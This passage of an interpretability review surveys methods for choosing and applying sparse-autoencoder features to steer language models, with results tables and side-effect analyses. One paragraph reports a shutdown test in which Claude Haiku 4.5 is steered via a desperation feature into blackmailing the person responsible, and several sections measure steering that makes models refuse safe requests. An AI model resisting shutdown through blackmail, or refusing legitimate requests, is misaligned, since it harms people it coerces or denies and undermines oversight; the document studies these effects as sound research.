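When Opus was given only the activating texts, which labels are usually based on, it did little better than guessing. Downstream connections helped more than favoured tokens did, but even with all the information, the right feature would rank between second and third out of five on average. Ten groups is a very small sample, and Goel and colleagues present the work as preliminary.

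One of their examples involves a disposition, where listing the tokens a feature favours is little help in choosing the right feature. In a test scenario, Claude Haiku 4.5 learns that it will be shut down and has a chance to blackmail the person responsible. It normally recognises the test and refuses. Several features seemed to be about desperation, but only one had connections that suggested acting on it rather than discussing it. Of these features, only that one made the model commit blackmail when turned up. This is a single case, but it suggests that a feature's connections can show whether it drives a behaviour or only talk about it.

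### Learning from right and wrong answers

Graded answers can show which features are active when a model does well. (Labelled data can also be used to name features, for anyone who treats an SAE, as *Steering LLMs?* (2026) does, as a set of linear probes whose labels are unknown.) Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025), in *CorrSteer*, let the model answer up to 4,000 questions and record each feature's activation on the tokens it generates, not on the prompt. For longer answers, they usually take the highest activation. With $z_i$ for the activation of feature i and y for whether the answer is correct, they calculate the correlation

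$$r_i = \frac{\text{Cov}(z_i, y)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(z_i)\,\text{Var}(y)}}$$

and select the features with the highest values. The steering strength for each feature is its average activation over the correct answers.

In every layer except the first, the main version of CorrSteer steers with the feature most correlated with correct answers. A feature can correlate with correct answers without helping to produce them, so a pruned version tests each of these features separately and keeps only those that raise accuracy on validation questions. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 2B on five of the eight benchmarks. The side effect ratio is the number of answers that steering turns from right to wrong, divided by the total number it turns from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

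| Benchmark | No steering | One feature per layer | Pruned | Side effect ratio, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 52.2% | 55.5% | 54.7% | 0.19 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions (social bias) | 59.5% | 62.1% | 66.0% | 0.00 |
| HarmBench (refusing harmful requests) | 46.6% | 73.8% | 66.1% | 0.09 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.8% | 3.7% | 3.8% | 0.21 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 54.4% | 40.3% | 53.1% | 0.59 |

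The gains were largest for refusal, a fixed tendency that the same steering can strengthen on every prompt. Performance on mathematics got worse, and the unpruned results had a standard deviation of 24 points between runs. Cho and colleagues suggest that a problem with several steps needs different steering at each step.

The gain on MMLU may come mostly from answer format, because the unsteered model often answered with something other than A, B, C or D. In one run, forcing it to pick one of the four letters raised its accuracy from 52.2% to 55.4%, compared with 56.3% for steering. Cho and colleagues argue that format explains only a small part of the gain, since most of it remained when they left out features for punctuation and code and kept those for subjects like medicine and mathematics. But they sorted the features by their Neuronpedia labels, which may not match their effects. In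 Llama 3.1 8B, the gain on MMLU was only 0.3 points.

Despite its name, the side effect ratio covers only the benchmark that the features are supposed to improve. It can show that steering breaks some correct answers on MMLU, but it would miss any harm to the model's translations or code. A better test of side effects comes from a separate experiment in which Cho and colleagues varied the strength of steering for refusal and also measured other behaviour:

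| Multiple of the default strength | Harmful requests refused | Safe requests refused | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.4% | 2.4% | 52.2% |
| 0.5 | 54.6% | 9.5% | 52.3% |
| 1 | 60.4% | 21.9% | 52.0% |
| 1.5 | 60.4% | 36.7% | 51.4% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 6.5% | 49.9% |

At the default strength, MMLU accuracy barely changed, but the model refused about 37 of the 169 safe requests, up from 4. Cho and colleagues describe this as avoiding indiscriminate refusal, which seems generous. Judged by a knowledge test alone, the steering would have appeared to have almost no side effects. At twice the default strength, the model broke down, and even the refusals mostly disappeared.

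Features chosen for one task can help or harm performance on another. Features chosen for MMLU raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder test in a similar format, from 14.0% to 19.7%, while features chosen for ambiguous BBQ questions lowered it to 11.0%. Poorly chosen features can do much more harm. When Cho and colleagues steered with one random feature per layer, MMLU accuracy fell to 6.3%. When they forced the model to choose a letter, accuracy was 28.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

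### Adding neighbouring features

Ranking features one at a time can miss part of a concept that the SAE has split across several features. If one of these is active much more often than the others, it may score highly while the others fall below the cut-off, even though they would steer just as well. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) reports signs of this in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B. When the lower-ranked half of the top 100 features was replaced with random samples from those ranked between 50th and 150th, some of the resulting sets steered better than the original 100.

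The method starts with any existing ranking of features based on positive and negative examples. To choose k features, it takes the top 2k as a pool and selects from the highest ranked down. With each feature it selects, it also adds that feature's nearest neighbours in the pool, measured by the cosine similarity of their directions, until it has k features in total. Neighbours that are less similar to the selected features get a lower steering strength.

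Liu and colleagues added this step to four existing rankings and tested them on three tasks: answering from a supplied text that contradicts what the model has learned, writing positively, and avoiding toxic language. Success rates always rose in the two smaller models, by between almost 0 and 4.5 points. In Gemma 3 12B, the gains were mostly under 2 points, and one result got slightly worse. The neighbours are not always obviously related. For a feature labelled as medical test results, for example, the step added a feature for punctuation marks.

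Fluency is the only side effect they measured, and it hardly changed. This doesn't show whether the models could still do arithmetic or recall facts. One of their own results shows how misleading a success rate can be by itself. When they used more features with one of the original rankings, Llama 2 7B collapsed and wrote nonsense. The toxicity detector classified the nonsense as harmless, so the model appeared to have become exceptionally good at avoiding toxic language.

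### Supervision, cost and side effects

The table puts the methods roughly in order of how much information about behaviour they need.

| Method | Behavioural data | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Output score | None; uses the feature's own favoured tokens | About 6 seconds per feature on one A40 GPU |
| Change in token confidence | None for the score; judged text to pick the best tier | One extra run of the model per feature |
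| Downstream connections | None for the connections; a prompt and candidate features for the ranking | A cross-layer transcoder, and a language model to read the lists |
| Gradients | Prompts with a specified answer | One backward pass per prompt, covering all features |
| Neighbouring features | Positive and negative examples | A similarity search, and validation data to set the number of neighbours |
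| CorrSteer | Graded answers, ideally about 4,000 | About 9 minutes on one RTX 5090 GPU; pruning adds a test of each selected feature |

At 6 seconds each, the output scores for a single dictionary of 16,000 features would take a little over a day to compute. CorrSteer is faster because it calculates all its correlations from the same answers, but someone has to supply a way to grade them. Without pruning, CorrSteer also selects features purely by correlation. The output score uses no behavioural data, but it gives better evidence of cause and effect because it intervenes on the model.

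None of these selection scores penalises harm to unrelated tasks, and a feature's effect on its target is a poor guide to that harm. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three features, the model filled recipes with invented codes, and 4.2% of answers degenerated into repetition or similarly poor text. Equally strong steering with three other features produced no codes, but 54.2% of answers degenerated in this way. An output score of 0.9 means that one favoured token became very likely after "In my experience,", but doesn't measure whether the model can still do arithmetic at that strength.

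## How a feature is applied during generation

The choice of feature sets only the direction of the change to the model's activations. The user also has to choose which operation to perform, at which layer, on which tokens and how strongly. Each of these choices affects how far the activations move from their normal values.

### One forward pass

To produce a token, a model runs through its layers in order, and steering interrupts this run at one of them. *Steering LLMs?* sets out the clamping procedure of Templeton and colleagues. At each token, the program takes these steps:

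1. Read the residual stream x at the chosen layer.
2. Encode x to get the activations, decode them to get the reconstruction x̂, and store the reconstruction error, e = x − x̂.
3. Replace the chosen feature's activation, $a_i$, with a fixed value c, leaving all the others alone.
4. Decode the edited activations.
5. Add e to the result and pass the sum to the next layer in place of x.

Most of this cancels out. Since the decoder is just a weighted sum, changing one activation from $a_i$ to c changes the reconstruction by exactly $(c - a_i)\,d_i$. Adding e back restores everything else, and the next layer receives

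$$x' = x + (c - a_i)\,d_i$$

Clamping a feature adds a multiple of its decoder direction, and the program recalculates the multiple at every token. The dictionary therefore contributes only the feature's current activation and the direction to push in.

### Adding, clamping, multiplying and zeroing

The other common operations follow the same pattern. The table compares them in an invented example where the decoder direction has length 1 and the residual vector has a norm (length) of 40. The last two columns show how far each operation moves the residual stream along the feature's direction, first on a token where the feature's activation is 3 and then on one where it is 0.

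| Operation | Formula | Push at activation 3 | Push at activation 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant, α = 12 | $x' = x + \alpha d_i$ | 12 | 12 |
| Clamp at c = 12 | $x' = x + (c - a_i)\,d_i$ | 9 | 12 |
| Multiply, with m = 3 | $x' = x + m\,a_i\,d_i$ | 9 | 0 |
| Set to zero | $x' = x - a_i\,d_i$ | −3 | 0 |

Adding a constant changes the vector by the same amount regardless of how active the feature already is. Clamping raises the feature to a fixed level, so it adds the most where the feature is absent. In the example, clamping adds 12 where the feature is absent, or 30% of the vector's norm, and 9 where the feature was already at 3, or 22.5%. Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature in conversations unrelated to bridges, so clamping added nearly the full clamp value at nearly every token.

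Multiplying a feature's activation or setting it to zero has no effect where the feature is inactive. This should make both methods safer for unrelated tasks, but it also means they can't introduce a subject that isn't already in the text. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) describe steering Llama 3.1 8B by multiplying a feature's output by 1 + m. Setting m to −1 removes the feature, and setting it to −2 reverses its sign, giving a negative activation that the SAE could never produce.

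Their results don't quite fit this description. When they set m to 10 for a feature about regret and mourning, the model continued "Summer is the time of the year where I" sorrowfully instead of happily. Either the feature was already slightly active on this cheerful opening, or the software added a constant.

Arad and colleagues add the chosen feature at a strength that varies with the prompt. The strength is a steering factor times the largest activation of any feature at that point, and it doesn't depend on whether the chosen feature is present.

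### What happens to the reconstruction error

Clamping reduces to a simple push only if the program adds e back. Arad and colleagues leave it out and pass on the edited reconstruction alone. With s for their steering factor and $a_{\max}$ for the highest activation, the next layer receives

$$x' = x + s\,a_{\max}\,d_i - e$$

The model then loses everything the SAE failed to rebuild, even with s at zero. This loss can disturb the model more than the steering does. In the invented example, suppose that e accounts for 20% of the vector's squared length. The length of e is then √0.2 × 40, or about 18, so leaving it out moves the stream further than the clamp does. An estimate of 20% is not too pessimistic, since the Claude 3 Sonnet reconstructions were missing up to 35% of the variance.

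*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* discusses an earlier finding that reconstruction error falls with dictionary size along a power law plus a constant. If that pattern continues, a larger dictionary will reduce the error but never eliminate it.

Dropping the error also makes side effects harder to measure. If a steered model without e scores worse than the original model, the lower score could come from the steering, the missing error or both. Running the model on the reconstruction with no feature changed would separate the two. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) avoid the problem in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* by adding the error back, so an imperfect reconstruction can't explain the losses they report.

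Adding the error e back can make a concept harder to remove. The error contains any part of the concept that the SAE missed, so that part reaches the later layers even when the feature is set to zero.

### Which layer

Templeton and colleagues worked at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet because they expected to find abstract features there. O'Brien and colleagues chose the sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, because their SAE reached a much lower training loss there than at other layers. A lower loss suggests better reconstruction, but not necessarily better steering. People who use public SAEs may have little choice of layer, since some collections cover only a few.

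Ronge and colleagues tried features throughout Llama 3.1 8B and found that the middle layers gave the best compromise between impact and control. Steering tended to make the output chaotic in early layers and to have little effect in late ones. They describe this pattern as a qualitative impression, but it makes sense because the earlier a change is made, the more layers build on it.

Another possible reason is that the norm of the residual stream grows as layers add to it, so a steering vector of the same size has less effect in later layers. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) reports an average norm of about 75 at layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B and 188 at layer 24. A steering vector of norm 10 is therefore 13% of the average norm at layer 22 and 5% at layer 24.

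However, differences in norm can't be the whole explanation. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) used a steering vector to make a model's prose calmer or stormier, starting from passages of Joseph Conrad's novella *Typhoon*. It tested eight strengths at each of 28 layers, setting each strength as a fraction of that layer's average norm. The middle layers were still the most effective.

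A middle layer may well be better for steering a mood or a style, which can appear in many different words. Arad and colleagues found that the features with high output scores are mostly in late layers, but they looked for features that promote a short list of particular words, and late layers are where a model settles on its next word.

### Which tokens

A model processes the whole prompt before it starts to reply, and each token of the reply then draws on the prompt through attention. Steering the prompt changes how the model represents the question, including the numbers in an arithmetic problem. Steering only the reply leaves the prompt's activations intact, but the model still has to use them while steering disturbs its activations for the reply.

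*Steering LLMs?* steers every token, including the marker that opens the text. Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* describes an early experiment that instead added an anger feature to GPT-2 XL at a single token. The feature gave a better trade-off than an existing steering vector for anger. Another option is to steer only when a prompt meets some condition, which is one way to limit side effects.

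The choice of tokens also affects the total amount of steering. Steering at every token of a 500-word answer applies the feature hundreds of times, and each word that changes as a result becomes part of the model's input for later tokens. A strength that is harmless at one token could therefore be too much when applied at every token.

### The Eiffel Tower Llama

*The Eiffel Tower Llama* (Louapre, 2025), an attempt to recreate Golden Gate Claude with an open model, is the most detailed public account of how to set the strength of a single feature. Louapre searched Neuronpedia for features about the Eiffel Tower in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found one clear match at layer 15, near the middle of the model. The feature's maximum recorded activation was 4.77.

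Louapre tried different strengths by hand and found that the right one depended on the prompt. When he asked "Who are you?", a strength of 8 made the model claim to be a large metal structure, and 11 produced repetitive gibberish. When he asked for business ideas, 8 had no obvious effect, and 11 made the model clearly mention the tower. Templeton and colleagues had used five to ten times a feature's maximum activation, which would be about 25 to 50 here, but Louapre found that strengths above 20 nearly always produced gibberish.

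He then searched systematically over steering strengths. To set an upper limit, he measured the norm of the residual stream at each layer on the opening lines of *Moby Dick*. The norm was roughly equal to the layer's number, so about 15 at layer 15, and adding a larger vector would outweigh the model's own activity. He added the feature's direction at strengths from 0 to about 15 and collected answers to 50 general instructions at each strength. A language model rated every answer from 0 to 2 for mentioning the tower, following the instruction and fluency. As a check that needed less computation, he also measured how often the answers repeated three-word sequences and how improbable the answers were under the unsteered model.

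To choose the best strength, he needed a way to combine the three ratings. Their ordinary average favoured not steering at all, because the unsteered model gets nearly full marks for fluency and following instructions. He used the harmonic mean instead, as the AxBench benchmark does:

$$H = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{r_{\text{concept}}} + \dfrac{1}{r_{\text{instruction}}} + \dfrac{1}{r_{\text{fluency}}}}$$

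If any rating is zero, H is taken as zero, so an answer that never mentions the tower scores no better than gibberish.

Below a strength of 5, the model behaved almost normally and did not mention the tower. Between 5 and 10, it mentioned the tower more often, but its fluency and instruction-following fell abruptly. Most of the change occurred at around 7 to 9. Above 10, the model mentioned the tower less often and wrote strings such as "E E E E E". The best strength was 8.5, which is 57% of the layer's typical norm and 1.8 times the feature's maximum activation.

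Steering did not work very well even at the best strength. On 400 further instructions, the steered model averaged 1.03 for mentioning the tower, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. The harmonic mean was 0.44, compared with 1.67 for an unsteered model told to mention the tower in every answer. Results also varied a lot between prompts at the same strength, so no single setting suited them all.

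The collapse at high strengths has a geometric explanation. Later layers normalise the stream before they use it, so its direction matters more than its length. If the feature's direction is at right angles to the original vector, a push of 57% of the norm turns the stream by about 30 degrees. A push of ten times the feature's maximum activation, which is more than three times the norm here, would turn it by over 70 degrees. With an even larger push, the stream points almost exactly along the feature's direction, so the prediction hardly depends on the prompt. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives this kind of limit for a transformer's next-token probabilities, using steering vectors made from contrasting examples.

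Louapre next clamped the feature at 8.5 instead of adding to it. The model mentioned the tower more often, with no loss of fluency, although AxBench had found clamping less effective than adding in Gemma models. He suggests that clamping may overcome other features that suppress the concept. This is hard to reconcile with the formula if he clamped the activation given by the encoder. That activation can't fall below zero, so clamping could never add more than 8.5, and would add less wherever the feature was already active. A simpler explanation may be that clamping avoids overshooting. On a token where the feature is naturally at its maximum, adding 8.5 takes it to about 13, whereas clamping holds it at 8.5. But this should also have made the text more fluent, and it didn't. Fluency did improve when he made the model's word choice less random and penalised tokens it had already used.

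### One feature or several

An SAE can split a concept across several features, but in two experiments, steering more than one of them improved overall results little or not at all. Louapre found eight Eiffel Tower features in four middle layers and used an automated search to set a separate strength for each. Compared with steering one feature, fluency and instruction-following improved, but mentions of the tower fell slightly, and the overall score was only marginally better. He thinks the features may be redundant, though his ratings were noisy enough that the search could have missed a better combination. O'Brien and colleagues clamped their two most promising refusal features to the same value, which worked no better than clamping one.

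Steering with more features also increases the total push. In the invented example, pushing by 12 along each of two directions at right angles moves the stream by 17. If the directions are similar, with a cosine of 0.8, it moves by almost 23. Comparing one feature with two at the same strength therefore also compares a smaller push with a larger one. To test whether the second feature itself helps, an experimenter would have to lower the individual strengths until the two features together pushed as far as the one feature alone.

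### Comparing strengths between studies

Published steering strengths vary widely. *Steering LLMs?* tried clamp values from 100 to 575 in Gemma 2 9B and chose the best one for each feature. O'Brien and colleagues clamped refusal features at 10 or 12 in Phi-3 Mini and at 2.5 in Llama 3.1 8B. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), which steered with vectors for different personas, tried strengths of up to 5,000 in a Gemma model and up to 500 in a Qwen model, because its activations were smaller than the Gemma model's.

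A steering strength means little without the norm of the residual stream it acts on. For example, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used a strength of 500 in Qwen3-1.7B, where the average norm was about 1,577. That is 59 times Louapre's best value of 8.5, but it is a smaller share of the norm in its own model, 32% compared with 57%.

Expressing strength as a multiple of a feature's maximum activation doesn't make strengths comparable across models. The maximum for Louapre's feature was about 32% of the norm, so ten times the maximum was overwhelming. Anthropic may have been able to use such high multiples in Claude 3 Sonnet because the Golden Gate Bridge feature's maximum was a much smaller fraction of the norm, but it hasn't published the figures needed to check. Templeton and colleagues also rescaled the model's activations before training their SAEs, so even their raw activations are in different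 units. For the same reasons, the range of −5 to 5 that Anthropic found safe in Claude 3 Sonnet is little help in predicting which values would be safe in another model.

A better measure is the length of the push as a fraction of the stream's typical length. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) calculates this as

$$\eta = \frac{|\alpha|\,\lVert v \rVert}{r}$$

where v is the steering vector and r is the average norm of the unsteered stream at that layer. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) instead scales the push to the norm of each token's own vector:

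$$x' = x + \eta\,\lVert x \rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The first method adds the same amount at every token, which is relatively small where the activation vector is unusually long. The second scales the amount added in proportion to the vector's length.

Relative strength makes the size of a push comparable between studies, but pushes of equal size can still have very different effects. In the *Typhoon* experiment, turning calm prose stormy was easier than turning stormy prose calm over the same range of relative strengths. Khan and colleagues tested 100 features in one layer of Gemma 2 2B, looking for the smallest strength at which each would raise the refusal rate by ten percentage points. 88 features reached this target at strengths between 2 and 10, while the other 12 did not reach it even at 20. Differences in norm can't explain this range, since all the features act on the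 same stream. When two features are compared at the same strength, one may have fewer side effects only because it has less effect overall, so a fair test would also match them on how much they change the intended behaviour.

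## How steering one feature disturbs other features

Steering with one feature can damage an unrelated skill in several ways. The feature's direction may overlap with the directions of other features. The SAE may have divided concepts badly, so that one feature represents part of a concept assigned to another. Later layers may use the same direction for another purpose. These are all forms of entanglement, in which changing one feature also changes other features or computation that other tasks use. The steering may also be strong enough to push the residual stream outside its normal range, in which case a push of that size in almost any direction would do harm.

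### Overlapping directions

Suppose steering adds 12 times a feature's decoder direction, which has length 1, to the residual stream, and a neighbouring feature's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.25 with it. The stream then moves by 12 × 0.25 = 3 along the neighbour's direction. If the neighbour's value before thresholding was 0 and its threshold is 2, it switches on with an activation of 3, even though nothing in the text relates to it. This assumes that the neighbour's encoder and decoder directions are the same. Training aligns them only loosely, so the real shift could be larger or smaller.

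Real neighbours are often closer than this. Khan and colleagues measured the cosines between refusal-related features and their neighbours at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. In a dictionary of 16,000 features, the nearest neighbour had an average cosine of 0.39, and the 50 nearest averaged 0.19. In a dictionary four times larger, these figures were 0.55 and 0.32. At those values, a push of 12 would move the nearest neighbour by 6.6 and the 50 nearest by almost 4 on average.

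Steering disturbs unrelated features much less. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the width of Qwen3-8B's residual stream, typically have a cosine of about 1/64, so the same push along one moves the activations by about 0.2 along the other. The nearest neighbours tend to have related meanings, so overlap predicts that steering with a bridge feature will bring up other landmarks. Overlap doesn't readily explain worse arithmetic, unless many small shifts add up or carry features across thresholds they were already close to.

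A feature's activation is a measurement of the language model's internal state. The model doesn't use the autoencoder's dictionary in its own computation, so when steering one feature also activates a neighbour with an overlapping direction, the overlap does harm only if later layers respond to the neighbour's direction.

### Split and absorbed features

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, name splitting and absorption as two weaknesses of learned features. In Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, the San Francisco feature split into eleven features in the largest dictionary. The fragments of a split concept probably have similar directions, so pushing along one also pushes along the others. Such splitting may be one reason larger dictionaries are more crowded.

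Absorption happens when a specific feature encodes information that a general feature would otherwise encode. Suppose a model represents Paris by adding a "city" direction and a "Paris" direction, which are at right angles and each have a strength of 1. If a dictionary has a separate feature for each direction, the sparsity penalty is 2λ whenever Paris comes up. A single feature along the diagonal reconstructs the same vector with an activation of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a Paris feature that includes the city direction, and the city feature stays off in texts about Paris.

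Steering with this Paris feature at a strength of 12 also pushes the stream by 8.5 along the city direction. Setting the city feature to zero to remove the idea of a city has no effect on texts about Paris, because the feature was already inactive there. In this example the dictionary causes both problems, since the language model itself keeps the two directions separate.

### Connections that ordinary text never uses

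Even a perfect dictionary wouldn't remove every unwanted connection. Features would still have to affect each other through a stream with relatively few dimensions, as Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) point out in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. A feature directly influences a later one to the extent that its decoder direction lines up with the direction the later feature reads. With so few dimensions, some pairs line up by accident. Turner and colleagues call such a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) had already described these weights as a central obstacle to explaining a whole network, as opposed to its behaviour on one example.

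An accidental connection between two features does no harm if they are never active together. Turner and colleagues recall that many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku joined features that were never active together in millions of tokens. Steering can activate such pairs together. If someone clamps a bridge feature at every token, it will be active alongside the features for long division, and training had little reason to weaken any accidental connection between them. No experiment has shown that this lowers benchmark scores, but it could explain damage to tasks unrelated to the steered concept. Such damage would be hard to predict from the downstream connections that Goel and colleagues list, because they weight each connection by how the two features occur together in ordinary text.

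### Pushing the stream out of range

A large push also shrinks the stream's original content, because later layers normalise the stream. If the stream has a norm of 40 and the push is at right angles to it, a push of 12 raises the norm to 41.8. After normalisation, the original content is 96% of the size it would have been without the push. A push of 40 reduces it to 71%, and a push of 120 to 32%. Whichever feature is steered, this shrinks everything the stream already represented, including the numbers in an arithmetic problem.

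Steering broke some of the outputs Khan and colleagues used to measure refusals, so they discarded any that had fewer than five tokens, repeated a token more than 15 times in a row, or were very improbable under the unsteered model. At layer 20, this removed about 24% of the results. At layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B, so many outputs collapsed that they left the layer out of their main analysis. They say the larger norm at that layer made the same steering strengths push about 2.5 times as hard. But under their own steering formula, a larger norm makes a fixed push relatively weaker, so the cause of the collapse is unclear.

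### The linear approximation

For a small push, the gradient estimate that helps to choose features can also predict side effects, whether they come from overlap or from later layers. If $\phi_j(h)$ is the activation of some later feature j when the stream at the steered layer is h, adding $\alpha d$ changes it by

$$\Delta u_j \approx \alpha\,\nabla\phi_j(h)\cdot d$$

A feature has few side effects if its direction d is nearly at right angles to the gradients of most later features.

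The formula can fail completely when a feature is inactive. The neighbour in the first example had an activation of zero and a threshold of 2. A tiny push leaves it at zero, so its gradient is zero and the formula predicts no change at any steering strength. But the push of 12 raises it to 3. If the neighbour had started at 5, the formula would have been exactly right.

Normalisation causes the opposite error, making the linear estimate too high. If the residual stream h has a norm of 40 and the steering vector is at right angles to it, the linear estimate of the feature's share of the normalised stream is α/40, where α is the steering strength. At a strength of 12, the estimate is 0.30, close to the true value of 0.29. At 120, the estimate is 3, but the true value is 0.95, and the share can never exceed 1. The gradient also depends on h, so an estimate from one prompt may not hold for another.

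### Predicting side effects before steering

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tested whether a feature's statistics can predict its side effects before steering. The study covers 300 features in each of four models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Duan added each feature's decoder direction to the stream with α = 1, at the last token of 48-token passages from Wikipedia. Some passages strongly activated the feature, some activated it weakly or not at all, and others were random. For each passage, Duan recorded the change in the logits, Δℓ, and the change in a fixed set of features from an SAE at a later layer.

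The first measure, stability, is about whether steering changes the logits in the same way every time. For n passages it is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\cos\!\left(\Delta\ell_i,\ \overline{\Delta\ell}\right)\right|$$

where $\overline{\Delta\ell}$ is the average change. A signed version leaves out the absolute value, so a feature also loses marks if its effect reverses in some passages. The other measure, collateral spread, is the average number of later features whose activations move by more than 0.05. Duan usually divides this by the average size of the change in the logits, so that a feature doesn't look worse merely for having a larger effect.

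Duan then fitted a regression to predict these measures from several kinds of statistics:

- the lengths of the feature's encoder and decoder directions, and how crowded the surrounding directions are
- how often the feature is active, and in what pattern
- which other features are active at the same time
- the feature's direct effect on the logits, as the logit lens calculates it

The main version left out the feature's activation strength, which served as a baseline. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and measured values for features held out of the fit, and the best single predictor of a side effect in each model.

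| Model | Signed stability | Number of later features moved | Best single predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.55 | 0.56 | Crowding, with more features moved (0.47) |
| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | Direct effect on logits, with more features moved (0.39) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.40 | 0.38 | Encoder length, with higher stability (0.35) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.63 | Direct effect on logits, with more features moved (0.46) |

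Averaged over eight measures, these correlations were 0.18 to 0.39 higher than those obtained by predicting from activation strength alone, and 0.19 to 0.45 higher than those obtained from how often the feature was active. The gains were smallest in Gemma, where the unsigned version of stability was unpredictable, with a correlation of 0.03.

The results give only inconsistent support to the overlap explanation. The correlation between crowding alone and the number of later features moved was 0.43 in GPT-2, 0.17 in Gemma and −0.05 in Pythia. It was 0.63 in Llama, but this partly reflects the size of the push. Llama's decoder directions vary in length, and Duan added them without rescaling them, so features with longer directions were pushed harder. After dividing by the size of the effect, the correlation fell to 0.47.

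Duan also tested whether the predictions could help someone choose features. He ranked features that the regression had not seen, took 25 to 32 from each end of the ranking, and steered with them on new passages. In the table, an asterisk marks a difference between the two groups with p below 0.05. Collateral, the number of later features moved per unit of effect, is not comparable between models.

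| Model | Stability, predicted clean | Stability, predicted messy | Collateral, predicted clean | Collateral, predicted messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610* | 0.538 | 3.49* | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879* | 0.803 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.433* | 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.209* | 0.281 |

The predictions worked on both measures only in GPT-2, where the difference in collateral was not significant under the strictest correction for multiple tests. In Llama, the features predicted to be clean had 26% less collateral, a useful reduction, but in Gemma they had only 4% less. The small gain in Gemma came from avoiding bad features, not from finding good ones, because a random group of features scored 0.434, almost the same as the clean group. When Duan repeated the Llama experiment with a dictionary four times larger, the same method no longer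 gave a significant improvement on either measure.

Stability was very low in the two larger models. In Gemma, the signed score was between 0.07 and 0.10. Even 256 unrelated effects of equal size would score about 0.06, because each effect is included in the average it is compared with. A small push on a Gemma feature therefore had almost no consistent effect on the logits, which fits Hoang and colleagues' finding that very few features in this model have a consistent effect. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found a similar weakness in steering vectors made from contrasting examples, which work less well when the differences between the paired examples point in different directions.

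These pushes were also much weaker than those used in practical steering. In GPT-2 and Gemma they barely changed the predicted probabilities, with an average KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two distributions) of 0.001 or less. Refusal features in Gemma 2 2B needed strengths of 2 to 10 to clearly affect behaviour. When Duan tried other strengths in GPT-2, the clean features had significantly less collateral at 0.5 and 1 but not at 2, which casts doubt on using the method at realistic strengths.

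The study also measures only shifts in features and logits, not scores on mathematics or factual questions. Duan's measure counts even intended shifts as collateral. For example, a feature for the colour green should move later features for colour names, since that is how it changes the answer. The number of features moved may also be a poor guide to lost capability, because a feature that moves a single important feature might ruin arithmetic even if one that moves 20 related features leaves it intact.

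### Are easily steered features less clean?

Khan and colleagues used similar geometry to predict the steering strength each refusal feature needs to raise refusals by their target of ten points. They chose features that were more active on harmful requests than on neutral text and that affected the output. They measured how crowded each feature was by averaging the cosines between its decoder direction and the 50 nearest others.

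Crowded features tended to need smaller steering strengths. Among features that reached the target, the rank correlation between crowding and required strength was −0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. In the 2B model it was −0.288 at layer 20, −0.512 at layer 22 and almost zero at layer 24. Correlations in Llama 3.1 8B were weaker, at around −0.2. In Qwen3-8B, crowding didn't predict the required strength among features that reached the target, and crowded features were more likely not to reach it at all. Even in Gemma, crowding helped rank features by the strength they needed but was almost no help in predicting the strength itself.

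Khan and colleagues suggest that steering a feature with many close neighbours also activates those neighbours, which help to produce the refusal. The neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average refusal direction as the neighbours of features that were hard to steer. But a feature whose neighbours point towards refusal probably points that way too, so it might need less steering strength even if its neighbours contributed nothing.

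If neighbours do help, steering the features that are easy to steer may also cause more side effects, because steering that activates helpful neighbours would activate unhelpful ones too. This is an inference, since Khan and colleagues left measuring side effects to later work. Duan's GPT-2 results fit the idea, because steering crowded features changed more of the later features. But in Gemma, where Khan and colleagues found their strongest correlation, crowding only weakly predicted collateral effects.

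Steering a crowded feature also takes a smaller push, which could cancel out the disadvantage. Suppose one feature has a typical cosine of 0.3 with its neighbours and must be steered at a strength of 3, while another has a cosine of 0.1 and must be steered at 10. The first moves its neighbours by 0.9 and the second by 1, which is about the same disturbance. The smaller push also makes up less of the normalised stream. Crowded features may therefore do more harm at equal strength but less harm for the same change in behaviour, and the second comparison is the one that matters to someone who wants more refusals. The neighbours that are activated may well be other refusal features, in which case the likely side effect is refusing safe requests rather than failing at mathematics.

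### One direction with four effects

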